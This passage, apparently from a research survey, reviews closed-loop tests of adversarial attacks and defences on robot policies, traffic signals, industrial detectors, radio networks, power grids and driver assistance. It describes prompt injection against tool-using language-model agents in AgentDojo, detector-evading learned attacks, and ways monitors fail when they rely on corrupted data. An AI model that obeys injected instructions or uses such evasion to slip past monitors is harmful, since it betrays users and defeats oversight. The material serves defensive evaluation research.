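Wu and colleagues also trained a recovery adapter, a small addition to the model's weights that helps it act correctly while the patch is present. They collected states the robot had reached under attack and kept those from which the original model succeeded if the patch disappeared but failed if it stayed. They trained the adapter to produce, from the patched image, the action the original model would have chosen from a clean one.

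The adapter was tested on patches it had not been trained on, which remained visible to the end. On LIBERO-Long, success was 7.7% without the adapter, 47.4% when it was switched on one chunk after onset, and 20.5% when it was switched on after five chunks. On LIBERO-Goal, the corresponding figures were 21.4%, 88.1% and 39.3%. Success without an attack stayed about the same.

Collecting states from attacked runs does not seem to have been necessary. A simpler method, which pasted patches onto ordinary training images, reached 48.7% success on LIBERO-Long when the adapter started after one chunk and 21.8% when it started after five. The test used 26 episodes with three training seeds, so a difference of about one percentage point is not meaningful. The delay affected success much more than the choice among methods that trained on patched images. Each chunk lasts 0.4 seconds, so taking two seconds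 to detect the patch, rather than 0.4, would cut the adapter's success rate by more than half.

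## What have such tests found outside driving?

A successful attack on a car usually causes visible harm within seconds. At a junction, in a factory or on a phone network, the harm tends to build up as waiting time, wear or lost capacity, so testers in these fields compare averages over many runs more often than they count crashes.

### Traffic signals that believe false reports

In *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026) attacked a learned traffic-light controller at a simulated junction in Cologne. Every ten seconds, the controller receives the queue length in each of eight incoming lanes and how long the vehicle at the front has waited, then chooses one of eight combinations of green lights. The simulator, SUMO, then moves the traffic, and the resulting queues form the next input.

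The vehicles report the queues by radio. The attacker controls the reports from only one of the junction's four approach roads, and can add false vehicles to them but cannot hide real ones. The limit on false vehicles applies to each lane, so a limit of ten allows up to twenty on this two-lane road.

The table shows average waiting times over eight runs with different random traffic. Without an attack, the wait was 5.3 seconds with the learned controller and 38.9 seconds with fixed timing.

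| False reports | Up to 10 vehicles per lane | Up to 20 vehicles per lane |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 9.8 s | 16.2 s |
| Chosen using a copy of the controller | 15.4 s | 27.2 s |
| Always the maximum | 17.5 s | 28.4 s |

The attack nearly tripled the average wait under the learned controller, but the wait was still shorter than under fixed timing. If these figures held on a real road, switching to fixed timing would lengthen the average wait, even though fixed timing uses no reports that anyone could falsify. The paper does not describe how the fixed plan was tuned, and a better plan might have narrowed the gap.

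The average also obscures differences between roads. With a limit of ten, the wait on the attacker's own road fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds, while on the other three roads it rose from 3.2 to 14.8. Waits on the other roads grew because the attacker's road received 66% of the green time, up from 46%. Saleh and colleagues also checked whether the controller was losing time by switching the lights too often, since each change requires three seconds of yellow, but it switched less often under attack, and yellow fell from 25% to 16% of the time.

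The attacker chose the false reports using a copy of the controller, trained by watching which lights the controller turned green. A copy that saw all four roads predicted the controller's choices with 99% accuracy, while one that saw only the attacker's road reached 79%. Waits were 16.7 seconds with the more accurate copy and 15.4 seconds with the less accurate one. At the higher limit, the less accurate copy did slightly more damage. The copy's offline accuracy therefore made almost no difference to the harm, and reporting the maximum worked at least as well as using either copy.

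Random reports did less damage, which Saleh and colleagues attribute to their lack of structure. But the number of false vehicles could account for most of the difference. If the random numbers were spread evenly between zero and the limit, they added half as many vehicles on average as always reporting the limit. Random reports with a limit of twenty would then add about ten vehicles per lane, and they caused a wait of 16.2 seconds, close to the 17.5 seconds from always reporting ten.

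Pausing the simulation while the controller computes should change little, and matters less here than in driving, because the controller is a small network that needs only a tiny part of its ten-second interval. The test's main weakness is that the controller accepts every report without checking it against a roadside sensor or a limit on how fast a queue can grow. The test also covers only one junction, and the controller in the main results was unusually vulnerable. When the researchers trained five others the same way, the attack with a limit of ten raised their average wait from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds, and none exceeded 13.3.

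### A detector in a liquid-mixing plant

Testing a detector differs from testing a controller because a detector may have no influence on what happens next. A traffic-light controller changes the queues it will measure ten seconds later. An intrusion detector monitors a process and raises an alarm, but the process continues as before unless someone or something responds. A test of a detector can therefore run on a real plant in real time and still be open-loop.

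The scoring also differs, using the detector's recall (the share of attacks it flags) and precision (the share of its alarms that are correct). Low recall does not show that an attack is dangerous, because an attacker who does nothing also avoids detection, so the test must also measure harm to the process. Here the benign run also shows how often the detector raises a false alarm.

In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) tested five neural-network detectors on a laboratory plant that mixes liquids from two tanks in a third. A Siemens industrial controller reads the liquid level and operates the valves and pump. The attack delays messages between the controller and the equipment without changing their contents. One learned policy sets when each delay starts and how long it lasts, and another selects which messages to delay. The researchers trained both policies in simulation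 and then tested them on the physical plant.

The five detectors found most attacks that delayed messages at random. They did much worse against the cautious version of the learned attack, which uses short delays to avoid detection.

| Attack | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Random delays | 84–99% | 82–99.7% |
| Learned, no knowledge of the detector | 69–70% | 51% |
| Learned, partial knowledge | 28–37% | 54–56% |
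| Learned, full knowledge | 0.1% or less | 52–75% |

The detector's precision of 51% is more worrying than its recall of 70%. If half of the test periods contained an attack, these figures would mean that the detector also raised an alarm in about two thirds of the normal periods. It would be barely better than guessing, and the plant's operators would soon ignore it.

Pasikhani and colleagues also compared the learned attack with simpler ones. The table gives the change in the plant's output, the change in how often its valves and other moving parts operated (a measure of wear), and the detectors' average recall.

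| Attack | Output | Wear | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random delays | −1.9% | +3.2% | 47% |
| Regular bursts of delay | −2.9% | +5.1% | 41% |
| Simple rule that maximises wear | −7.8% | +15.0% | 58% |
| Learned, cautious | −4.1% | +7.9% | 18% |
| Learned, aggressive | −9.8% | +17.1% | 36% |

The cautious attack did about twice as much damage as random delays and was much harder to detect. The simple rule did even more damage, but the detectors caught it more often, so learning mainly helped the attacker avoid detection.

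The paper's recall figures are inconsistent. The cautious attack's average recall is 18% in this comparison, 6.3% in another, and about 34% when the main results are averaged over all three levels of knowledge. The random delays here were also much harder to detect than those in the first table, perhaps because they were milder. The ranking of the attacks is more credible than any single percentage.

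Since the plant is real, it keeps running while the attacker computes. Industrial controllers typically repeat their cycle every 1 to 50 milliseconds. On an industrial computer, the attacker's two policies took 3.2 and 2.7 milliseconds per decision, or 5.9 if they run one after the other. That is fast enough for most of these cycles but too slow for the shortest. On a Jetson AGX Orin, the two policies took 0.85 milliseconds in total, which would fit even a one-millisecond cycle.

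The study does not report the detectors' latency, or how long an attack ran before the first alarm. For an attack that wears out equipment over weeks, the time to the first alarm matters more than recall. A detector with low recall per period may still catch a long attack. For example, if a detector flags 30% of the periods that contain an attack, and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses ten such periods in a row is $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%. Real misses probably cluster, as they do with stop signs, so the true chance could be much higher.

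The main weakness of the design is that the plant doesn't react to alarms. To close the loop around the detector, the tester could let an alarm stop the filling or switch the plant to a slower mode. False alarms would then reduce output too, and an attacker might try to cause them.

### Radio networks with a deadline

Mobile networks increasingly use learned software to manage their radio links. Open Radio Access Network, or O-RAN, is a set of standards that lets operators combine base-station equipment and software from different suppliers. Applications called xApps read measurements from the network and send control decisions in a loop that takes between 10 milliseconds and 1 second. Slower applications called rApps handle decisions that can wait longer than a second.

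*Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN*, by Sapavath, Kim and colleagues (2023), is an early example. The xApp under test receives a picture of the radio signal's frequencies over time and classifies the signal as clean or affected by one of two kinds of interference. The base station, simulated in MATLAB, then does nothing if the signal is clean, moves to another frequency if the interference is steady, or switches to a simpler way of encoding data if the interference sweeps across frequencies.

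The attacker is another xApp, which has access to the classifier's weights and alters the pictures in a database that both applications use. Without an attack, the classifier was right 99.9% of the time on simulated signals. A very small change to each picture reduced its accuracy to zero, while a cruder attack reduced it to about 33%, no better than guessing among three answers.

The harm to the network depends on which error the classifier makes. If it mislabels a clean signal as sweeping interference, the base station slows down unnecessarily. With $M$ signal values, each symbol carries $\log_2 M$ bits, so going from 256 values to 32 cuts the data per symbol from 8 bits to 5. An error that only makes the base station change frequency might do far less harm. Sapavath and colleagues found that the attacked classifier often labeled signals as sweeping interference, average capacity fell,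 and the network lost more bits. They show these losses only in charts.

That study closes only part of the loop. The base station acts on the xApp's output, but the paper describes no step in which the new frequency or encoding changes the next picture. The simulation can therefore show the immediate harm from a wrong output, but not whether the network would then recover or get worse. The paper also gives no timings, so it does not show whether the attacker could alter each picture before the classifier processed it.

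Chiejina and colleagues (2024), as summarised in *Plan2Cleanse* (2026), also found that attacks on these applications could degrade the network and manipulate its control decisions. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) addresses the timing problem. Calculating a new change for every input may be too slow to attack an xApp, as it may be for a moving car, so the paper's attack includes a single precomputed pattern that misleads the model on many different inputs.

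Gajjar and colleagues tested the interference xApp on a laboratory network with real LTE and 5G radio links, and a power-saving rApp on a commercial emulator. Their attacker did not know the models' weights but could observe their inputs and outputs, and used these to train a copy of each model. The attack was about as effective as earlier attacks in which the attacker had full knowledge of the model. This is stronger evidence than the 2023 result, because the attacker knew less and had to work within the network's time limits.

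More recent O-RAN research has turned to applications that control the network directly. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) describes xApps that learn by trial and error to schedule users and share out radio capacity. Training them is expensive, so operators may obtain them ready-made from other companies, and someone may have hidden a harmful behaviour in them. Such an attack is in the model's weights before the test begins, and the tester can discover it only by finding the input that triggers it. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (2026), a survey, adds that attackers can feed false performance measurements into the fast loop through a compromised base-station component.

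Security measures also affect the loop's timing. *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (2026) notes that encrypting the link between the controller and the base station adds 57 bytes to each packet and some delay. A test without encryption therefore runs the loop slightly faster than the protected network would.

### Robots that fail and robots that do something else

*BadWAM* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2026) attacked robot policies called world-action models, which learn to predict both how a scene will change and what the robot should do. At each planning step, the policy receives camera images and an instruction, and returns a batch of movements. The simulated robot carries out some of them, and the next images show the result.

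The attack alters the images digitally before they reach the policy, changing no colour value by more than about 8 on a scale of 255. The attacker does not know the policy's weights, so they try small changes and keep the one that shifts the robot's movements the most. The table shows the share of tasks completed on two benchmarks, LIBERO (800 runs per result) and RoboTwin (1,000 runs per result).

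| Policy | LIBERO, no attack | LIBERO, attacked | RoboTwin, no attack | RoboTwin, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-only | 96.5% | 43.1% | 92.1% | 84.4% |
| Joint | 98.1% | 61.5% | 93.3% | 86.0% |
| IDM | 98.4% | 66.1% | 92.9% | 75.4% |

The action-only policy produces movements without first generating a picture of the future. The joint policy generates both together, and the IDM policy predicts the future and then works out the movements. The fall from 96.5% to 43.1% is by far the largest in the table. On RoboTwin, the same type of policy lost less than 8 percentage points, so the result depends heavily on the benchmark.

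Random noise was enough to cause much of the damage on LIBERO. Noise with the same limit as the attack reduced the joint policy's success from 98.1% to 71.0%, and the attack reduced it to 61.5%. Noise alone therefore accounts for 27 of the 37 points lost, and for 23 of 32 with the IDM policy. Li and colleagues describe random noise as much weaker than the attack, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. The comparison may even overstate the attack's advantage, because evenly distributed noise changes most pixels by much less than the limit. A better control would match the average size of the change as well as the maximum.

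The attack's other weakness is its speed. With the joint policy, the attacker's calculation took between 2.6 and 28.7 seconds per planning step, depending on how many changes it tried. The default setting would take about 15 seconds if the time grows linearly with the number of changes. The attack then applies the result to the image it started from, although a real robot would have moved by then. Li and colleagues point out that their prototype also collects statistics and is not optimised for speed, but it would have to become much faster to keep up with a moving arm.

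They also tried an attack that avoids this problem. An attacker who knows the policy's weights calculates one change at the start of a run and keeps it throughout. This reduced success to 49.2% for the joint policy and 52.8% for IDM. The timing of this attack is more plausible, but the attacker needs to know much more.

A further experiment tested whether a robot could fail while its prediction of the future still looked normal. That would matter if a safety system approved movements by checking the predicted images. When the attacker tried to preserve the prediction, the joint policy still completed only 63.0% of its LIBERO tasks. Among attacks with similar success, however, trying to preserve the prediction reduced the change in the predicted future by only 7%, from 14.01 to 13.04 on the study's scale. The researchers did not test a safety system, so it is unclear whether one would detect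 the difference.

Making a robot fail is easier than making it complete a different task. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the harder goal in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*. In one case, the user asks the robot to push a plate in front of a stove, but the attacker wants it to open a drawer. The attacker knows the model's weights and prepares a single image change that stays the same during the run, so the simulator does not have to wait for the attacker.

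An attacker usually prepares such an attack offline, by recording the robot doing the other task and searching for a change that makes the model imitate those movements on the recorded images. But the attacked robot soon reaches positions that are not in the recording. Ye and colleagues instead ran the robot with the attack in place, recorded where it went, and checked what the model would do from there if given the attacker's task. They used these actions to improve the attack, then repeated the process. DAgger, a training method, uses the same idea to correct a model in the states it reaches.

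Across five models on LIBERO, the offline attack made the robot complete the attacker's task in 46.9% of runs, and the attack prepared in the loop did so in 85.2%. These runs reused the object arrangements from the preparation, which favours both attacks. With new arrangements, the rates were 43.2% and 75.9%, which better estimate how well the attacks work in general.

An attack's offline score can be misleading. In one robot study, three attacks prepared offline matched the desired movements on recorded images more closely than the closed-loop attack did, but only the closed-loop attack succeeded when the robot ran. This is clearer evidence than the similar mismatch with adversarial vehicle shapes in driving, because the robot study also tested its attacks on new arrangements.

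For one of the models, an attack with fixed targets succeeded in 43.6% of runs. Updating the targets for the positions the robot reached raised this to 58.4%. Concentrating on the point where the robot stopped making progress, while preserving what it already did correctly, raised it to 89.2%. This last step, which used the runs to decide where to improve the attack, accounted for about two thirds of the total gain.

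Closed-loop preparation helped less when the attacker could change only a small patch of the image. Average success rose from 46.6% to 53.5%, but for one model it fell from 23.6% to 19.2%. Rewording the instruction could also make an attack less effective. In a second simulator, an attack on a model that writes out its reasoning succeeded in 72.8% of runs with the original instruction, but in only 19.6% when the user rephrased it.

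Random noise almost never made the robot complete the attacker's task (0.1% of the time or less on LIBERO), but in BadWAM it caused most of the damage to the two policies discussed above. The results differ because the tests measured different outcomes. Noise can make a robot fail to pick up a bowl in many ways, but it is very unlikely to make the robot open a particular drawer. A test of redirection therefore gives clearer evidence that the attacker is controlling the robot.

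Ye and colleagues also printed their patches and tested them on a real arm. The user asked for a toy bee, and the attacker tried to make the robot pick up a watch instead. The closed-loop patch succeeded in 8 of 15 trials and the offline patch in 4 of 15. This shows that the attack can work outside a simulator, but not that closed-loop preparation caused the higher success rate, because a gap at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time if the two patches were equally good. The design's main weakness is that the attacker needs the model's weights and repeated runs with the robot to prepare the attack.

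### Agents that use software tools

Language-model agents can also change the environment they later observe, for example by sending an email or moving money between accounts. AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, tests them in simulated offices, banks, travel services and workplace chats. The agent receives a task from a user, calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. The attack is in the text that a tool returns, such as an email containing an instruction to forward private messages to a stranger.

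AgentDojo uses three measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

All three are necessary because an attack can fail to achieve its goal and still ruin the user's task. Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks without an attack. Under attack, it completes 60, carries out the attacker's instruction in 25, and does neither in the other 15. Utility has fallen by 20 points, but the attacker succeeded in 25 tasks, so some of those must be tasks the agent would have failed anyway. An agent that refused every request would never carry out an attacker's instruction, but it would also complete none of the user's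 tasks.

The paired tests of web agents in *AdvSim2Real* measured disruption of the user's task, so their results are not directly comparable with AgentDojo's targeted success rate.

AgentDojo's world changes only when the agent calls a tool, so no new email arrives while the model is thinking. This distorts the test less than pausing traffic around a moving car does, because many office tasks can wait. But the benchmark cannot test an attack that slows the agent down until it misses a payment deadline, or one that changes a web page after the agent reads it and before it clicks. Testing these attacks would require a simulated world with its own clock and events that happen whether or not the agent acts.

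### What the designs control and leave out

All five fields use a benign baseline, but they differ in what else they compare with the attack and in how they treat time.

| Test | Other comparisons | How time passes | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signals | Random reports, constant maximum, fixed timing | One decision every ten seconds | Any check on the reports |
| Industrial detectors | Random and regular delays | Real time | Any response to an alarm |
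| Radio, 2023 | A cruder attack | No timings reported | The effect of a response on the next input |
| Robots, BadWAM | Random noise, attacker with full knowledge | The world waits for the attacker | Movement during the attacker's calculation |
| Robots, redirection | Random noise, offline attack | The attack is ready before the run | An attacker without the model's weights |
| Software agents | Separate scores for the user's and the attacker's goals | The world changes only through tool calls | Events that the agent does not cause |

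The simplest comparisons changed the interpretation most. An attack that simply reported the maximum queue every time showed that the attacker at the junction did not need a copy of the controller. Two of the robot policies were fragile even to random noise. In both cases, comparing only benign and attacked runs would have overstated the importance of the attacker's method. The 2023 radio study has no such control, so it cannot show how much random changes to the pictures would have reduced capacity.

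None of the tests measures what happens after the attack stops. This omission matters most where the effects accumulate. At the junction, the false vehicles could disappear from the reports at once, but the real queues on the other three roads would take time to clear. In the mixing plant, the extra wear would remain. Wu and colleagues' experiments with removing a patch show how to measure recovery for a robot arm, and the same method would work at a traffic light. The tester would stop the false reports after a set time and measure how long the average wait takes to return to its level without an attack.

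## How should a defence be tested in the loop?

A defence can change a system's behaviour even when nobody is attacking it. A filter may remove something useful from a clean image, or a monitor may stop a robot that was working properly. Testers therefore need four kinds of run: with and without the attack, each with and without the defence.

### Four runs

Let $S_{00}$ be the success rate with neither the attack nor the defence, $S_{10}$ with the attack alone, $S_{01}$ with the defence alone, and $S_{11}$ with both. If all four use the same scenarios, seeds and clock, then

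$$\text{cost}=S_{00}-S_{01},\qquad \text{benefit}=S_{11}-S_{10},\qquad \text{recovery}=\frac{S_{11}-S_{10}}{S_{00}-S_{10}}.$$

A recovery of 1 means the defence restored normal performance, and 0 means it did not help. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates this fraction from a score for progress and speed instead of the success rate.

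*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) reports all four rates for two robot models in the LIBERO simulator. The paper's defence uses the robot's joint sensors to work out where the arm should appear in the camera image, then compares this with where the model's visual features place it. If the two disagree, it hides the suspicious parts of the image from the model and lets the robot continue. The table shows successes in 100 runs.

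| Model, tasks and attack | Neither | Defence only | Attack only | Both | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, long tasks, VLA-Hijack | 53 | 55 | 7 | 42 | 76% |
| π0, long tasks, VLA-Hijack | 85 | 85 | 8 | 82 | 96% |
| π0, object tasks, UPA-RFAS | 95 | 94 | 97 | 98 | Not meaningful |

In the last row, the robot did just as well under attack without the defence as with it, so the 98 successes don't show that the defence helped. The attack caused no loss for the defence to recover, so the −50% that the formula gives has no useful meaning.

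A real robot arm succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without an attack, 5 of 20 with a patch in view, and 16 of 20 with both the patch and the defence. The researchers report no trials with the defence alone, so we don't know whether it interferes with the arm's normal work.

The fourth kind of run can also reveal failures that neither the attack nor the defence causes alone. In the study by Benaharon and colleagues, AI coding agents wrote attack and defence programs for a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk three metres. The robot reached the goal in all eight runs with neither program and all eight with the defence alone. It also reached the goal under 10 of the 40 attacks when it had no defence. But when the researchers ran each of those ten attacks three times with the defence on, the robot reached the goal in only 14 of 30 runs. Each attack had only one run without the defence, so some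 of the ten may have failed by luck. They may also have triggered harmful actions by the defence. The study's scoring excludes attacks that did not stop the undefended robot, so it would not count this kind of failure.

### A perfect score for a defence that always stops

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, an August survey of attacks and defences for robots, define attack reduction as

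$$\Delta\text{ASR}=\text{ASR}_0-\text{ASR}_d,$$

where $\text{ASR}_0$ is the attack's success rate without the defence and $\text{ASR}_d$ its success rate with it. They recommend reporting it together with the loss of benign performance, false stops, added latency, the number of interventions and how often the system recovers.

Suppose a delivery car drives 100 routes under each condition, and the attacker wants to cause a collision. One defence stops the car as soon as it sets off, while the other intervenes only when its detector raises an alarm.

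| | No defence | Always stops | Selective defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions under attack | 60 | 0 | 12 |
| Attack reduction | | 60 points | 48 points |
| Routes completed under attack | 35 | 0 | 75 |
| Routes completed without an attack | 90 | 0 | 87 |

The defence that always stops the car achieves the largest possible attack reduction, but the car never delivers anything. Its perfect score also depends on the attacker's goal, because an attacker who wanted to strand the car would succeed every time.

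The selective defence loses deliveries too, and how much that matters depends on how often attacks happen. If one route in 1,000 is attacked, then over 100,000 routes the defence prevents 48 collisions but loses almost 3,000 deliveries, or about 60 for each collision prevented. That may well be worthwhile, but attack reduction alone is not enough to judge whether it is.

A low false-alarm rate per frame can still produce many false stops. The detector built by Wang, Xu and Li wrongly flags an average of 1.7% of clean frames with OpenVLA. If these errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 frames would be

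$$1-0.983^{100}\approx 82\%.$$

False alarms do little harm to the robot, because the defence responds to an alarm by hiding only part of the image. With the same detector, a defence that stopped the robot at every alarm would ruin most benign runs.

### The time budget

A defence could avoid many false stops by waiting for two alarms in a row. If errors were independent, this would cut the chance of a false stop in 100 frames from 82% to about 3%. Real errors are more likely to cluster, so the improvement would be smaller. Each extra frame of waiting also delays the response to a real attack.

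Like a human driver, a defence must both detect the attack and respond to it within the time-to-hazard. Its detection time includes any time spent waiting for frames as well as computing time.

In the stop-sign example, the car must brake about 0.75 seconds after its detector can first reliably find a clean sign. Suppose a defence takes 0.1 seconds to compute, then removes the effect of the patch. If it waits for five suspicious frames at 20 frames a second, it acts after 0.3 seconds, which leaves enough time for the four detections the tracker needs. If it waits for twelve, it acts after 0.65 seconds, which leaves only about two frames, and the car brakes too late even though the defence correctly identified the attack.

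A tester should check this limit for each run, because an average detection time can hide the runs in which the defence was too slow. The success rate of the robot arm's recovery adapter fell by more than half when the adapter started after two seconds instead of 0.4. The duration of the attack also matters. In the tests of RACF, most of the defended car's failures came from the longest attacks.

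Liu and colleagues point out that large language or vision-language models may be too slow to check every robot movement. They suggest running simple geometric checks at every control step and calling the larger model less often, or when something looks wrong. The tester must then measure the delay of both checks, since the fast one may miss an attack that the slow one would catch.

### Brakes, drivers and command limits in OpenPilot

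*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* shows how several defences can work together or interfere with each other. The study connected OpenPilot to MetaDrive and tested six high-risk situations, such as a car ahead braking suddenly or another vehicle cutting in. The car approached the vehicle ahead at 50 mph from one of two starting distances, and the researchers repeated each combination ten times.

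The attacks changed the driving model's outputs directly instead of rendering patches, using amounts taken from earlier patch studies. One attack falsified the distance to the vehicle ahead by 10 to 38 metres, another changed the planned curvature of the car's path by 3%, and a third did both. Each attack was run 120 times with each set of interventions.

The main interventions were:

- automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes harder as the estimated time to collision falls. One version used the falsified distance and another had its own secure sensor.
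- a simulated driver, who reacted after 2.5 seconds. The driver braked hard after a collision warning, unexpected acceleration or a dangerous approach, and steered back to the centre if the car came too close to a lane line.
- a check on OpenPilot's commands, which blocked acceleration above 2 metres per second squared and braking above 3.5.

AEB had the highest priority and could override the driver, while the command check had the lowest. The researchers also tested a small neural network that took over the controls when its commands differed too much from OpenPilot's. The network received correct sensor data throughout.

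Every attacked run ended in an accident when no intervention was active. The table shows the percentage of runs without an accident when the interventions were active.

| Interventions | False distance | False curvature | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
| Driver and command check | 45.0% | 45.8% | 38.3% |
| Driver, check and AEB using false data | 50.8% | 47.3% | 50.0% |
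| Driver, check and AEB with its own sensor | 100% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| AEB using false data | 19.2% | 40.0% | 25.8% |
| AEB with its own sensor | 100% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| Neural network | 32.5% | 40.0% | 23.1% |

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) prevented every accident caused by false distances when it had its own sensor, but only 19.2% when it used the falsified distance. This strongly supports Liu and colleagues' warning that a monitor may offer little protection if it relies on the same corrupted data as the system it monitors. The separate sensor made almost no difference when only the curvature was false, because the distance data were correct. AEB still prevented about 40% of those accidents by stopping the car before it left the lane.

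Under false distances, the neural network reduced forward collisions from 82.5% of runs to 1.7%, but accidents from leaving the lane or hitting vehicles to the side rose from 17.5% to 65.8%. A test that counted only forward collisions would have rated the network almost as highly as AEB with its own sensor.

When both values were false, the driver alone prevented 69.2% of accidents. Adding the command check lowered this to 38.3%, and adding AEB as well raised it to only 50.0% or 51.7%. These results do not fit the researchers' explanation that AEB's priority over the driver caused the drop. It isn't clear why the rate fell when the command check was added, since the check slightly helped the driver when only the distance was false. The study has no runs with the driver and AEB but no command check, which would help to separate the effects of AEB and the check.

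Slippery roads also reduced protection. With the driver, command check and AEB using false data, the share of false-curvature accidents prevented fell from 47.3% on a dry road to 18.3% with a quarter of the normal friction.

OpenPilot also had accidents in 12 of its 120 benign runs, ten of them when the car ahead braked suddenly on a curve. The study gives no separate results for benign runs with the interventions on, so it can't show whether the interventions would have prevented those accidents or how often they would have braked needlessly.

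### A power grid that relabels its sensors

In *ROAM*, Haider, Mali and colleagues (October 2026) trained an attacker against their defence. A power grid's control centre uses sensor readings of voltage and current to estimate the state of the grid and adjust the generators. An attacker who knows which reading belongs to which sensor can falsify several readings consistently enough to pass the usual error checks.

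ROAM shuffles the sensors' labels so that a false reading is often attached to the wrong sensor, where it is easier to detect. The control centre then restores the correct order using a secret key, a prediction of each sensor's reading, or both. A learned controller repeatedly selects how many labels to shuffle, which ones, and how to restore them.

The researchers first used attacks from a fixed collection. They then trained an attacker that could observe ROAM's latest settings, retrained ROAM against that attacker, and trained the attacker again against the updated ROAM. The table compares the results on three standard test grids. An attack counts as stealthy if it reaches its intended sensor and escapes detection. The estimation error is the relative error in the readings the attacker targeted.

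| Grid size | Stealthy, fixed attacks | Stealthy, trained attacker | Error, fixed attacks | Error, trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 nodes | 2.2% | 2.6% | 14.6% | 38.2% |
| 57 nodes | 2.9% | 1.8% | 31.9% | 57.8% |
| 118 nodes | 1.7% | 1.1% | 5.0% | 20.6% |

On the two larger grids, the trained attacker had a lower stealth rate but caused much more error. This is plausible because its training reward gave more weight to damage than to avoiding detection. Measuring only stealth would have made ROAM seem to cope better with the stronger attacker. The paper reports that error increased by at most 2.6 times, but its figures for the 118-node grid show a fourfold increase.

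The trained attacker also changed the comparison between defences. On the 118-node grid, a second version of ROAM, trained with another learning method, had an error of 17.7% under fixed attacks, compared with 5.0% for the main version. Under the trained attacker, their errors were almost equal, at 19.4% and 20.6%.

The paper doesn't report a run in which the trained attacker faces an undefended grid. In a separate test on the 14-node grid, fixed attacks caused an error of 31.1% with no shuffling, less than the 38.2% that the trained attacker caused with ROAM on. The published results don't show how much damage ROAM prevented, though the trained attacker might have done far more without it.

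Haider and colleagues then ran ROAM in a hardware-in-the-loop test, with the 118-node grid on a real-time simulator. The testbed had 18 simulated sensors and one real one, and ROAM updated its settings every three seconds. Shuffling took 17.97 milliseconds on average and 56.28 at most. During a coordinated attack on several sensors, ROAM neutralised 290 of 342 attacked frames, or 84.8%.

The shuffling time is only part of the delay. After ROAM chose a new order, the generator control loop took 77.86 milliseconds on average to process its first frame under that order, and 382.77 milliseconds at worst. This period, which the researchers call the blind window, averaged 2.6% of each three-second cycle and reached 12.8%. Sensors of this kind send a frame every 17 to 33 milliseconds, so the longest window covered at least 11 frames. An attacker who could predict these windows might concentrate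 attacks in them. The hardware test does not appear to have used the trained attacker, so it can't show whether a trained attacker would learn to do this.

### Filtering false measurements in a substation

Cibin, Boringa and colleagues ran all four combinations on hardware in *Evaluation of a Low-Latency, High-Accuracy Intrusion Prevention System for Digital Substations*. In a digital substation, a protection relay receives current and voltage measurements over a network and opens a circuit breaker when there is a fault. The attacker sends a second stream, containing false measurements, under the real sender's identity.

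The defence ran on a Raspberry Pi between the network and an industrial relay, while a real-time simulator modelled the power system. It uses a statistical model of when each measurement should arrive. If two measurements arrive for the same place in the sequence, it forwards the one whose arrival time is more likely to be genuine.

The researchers ran the four combinations both with and without an electrical fault, because the attack disabled the relay, which affected the power system only when the relay was needed. When a fault occurred during the attack with no defence, the breaker stayed closed. With the defence on, the relay cleared the fault during the attack. In one example it took 106 milliseconds, compared with 102 in a run with neither the attack nor the defence.

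They also ran the Raspberry Pi with the defence switched off, so that it only passed messages through. The table shows how long the relay took to issue its first command after a fault, averaged over 1,000 runs with no attack.

| Set-up | Average delay |
|---|---|
| No Raspberry Pi | 55.559 ms |
| Raspberry Pi only passes messages through | 55.655 ms |
| Raspberry Pi runs the defence | 55.807 ms |

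The extra set-up splits the delay into an estimated 152 microseconds from the defence's software and 96 microseconds from the device itself. But individual runs varied by about 2.6 milliseconds, so even with 1,000 runs per set-up, the 95% interval for the software's delay is roughly −80 to 380 microseconds. The direct measurement of 99 microseconds to process each message is more informative. Both figures for the software are small compared with the relay's 55 milliseconds.

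Without an attack, the defence discarded no genuine measurements. During attacks, it blocked 99.9% of false measurements and discarded 0.03% of genuine ones. These errors never made the relay malfunction, because a malfunction takes several false measurements in a row.

There is less evidence about attacks than about delay, with only five runs for each attacked condition. The attacker tried to match the expected arrival times, and the researchers selected the five best-timed attempts, which makes the test harder for the defence. But they left for future work attackers who can closely reproduce the whole pattern of arrival times. These are the most important attackers still to test, because the defence depends on that pattern.

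### Fixed and adaptive attackers

A fixed attacker uses the same attack whether or not there is a defence. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack against it. A defence's success against a fixed attack is weak evidence that it works, because the defence may depend on a feature of that attack that an adaptive attacker could easily change. For example, the GPS rule in some driving agents protects the steering only while the attacker can't falsify the GPS.

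Benaharon and colleagues observed this in a second experiment with the Autoware driving system in CARLA. The coding agents revised their attacks and defences over eight rounds, and each side could read the programs its opponent had used in the previous round. In the third round, a new defence took direct control of the car when an attack held it back, and the car completed all five runs. In the fourth, an attacker exploited a rule that made the defence switch itself off when another program was sending commands, and the car crashed. A test that ended after the third round would have recorded no failures for this defence.

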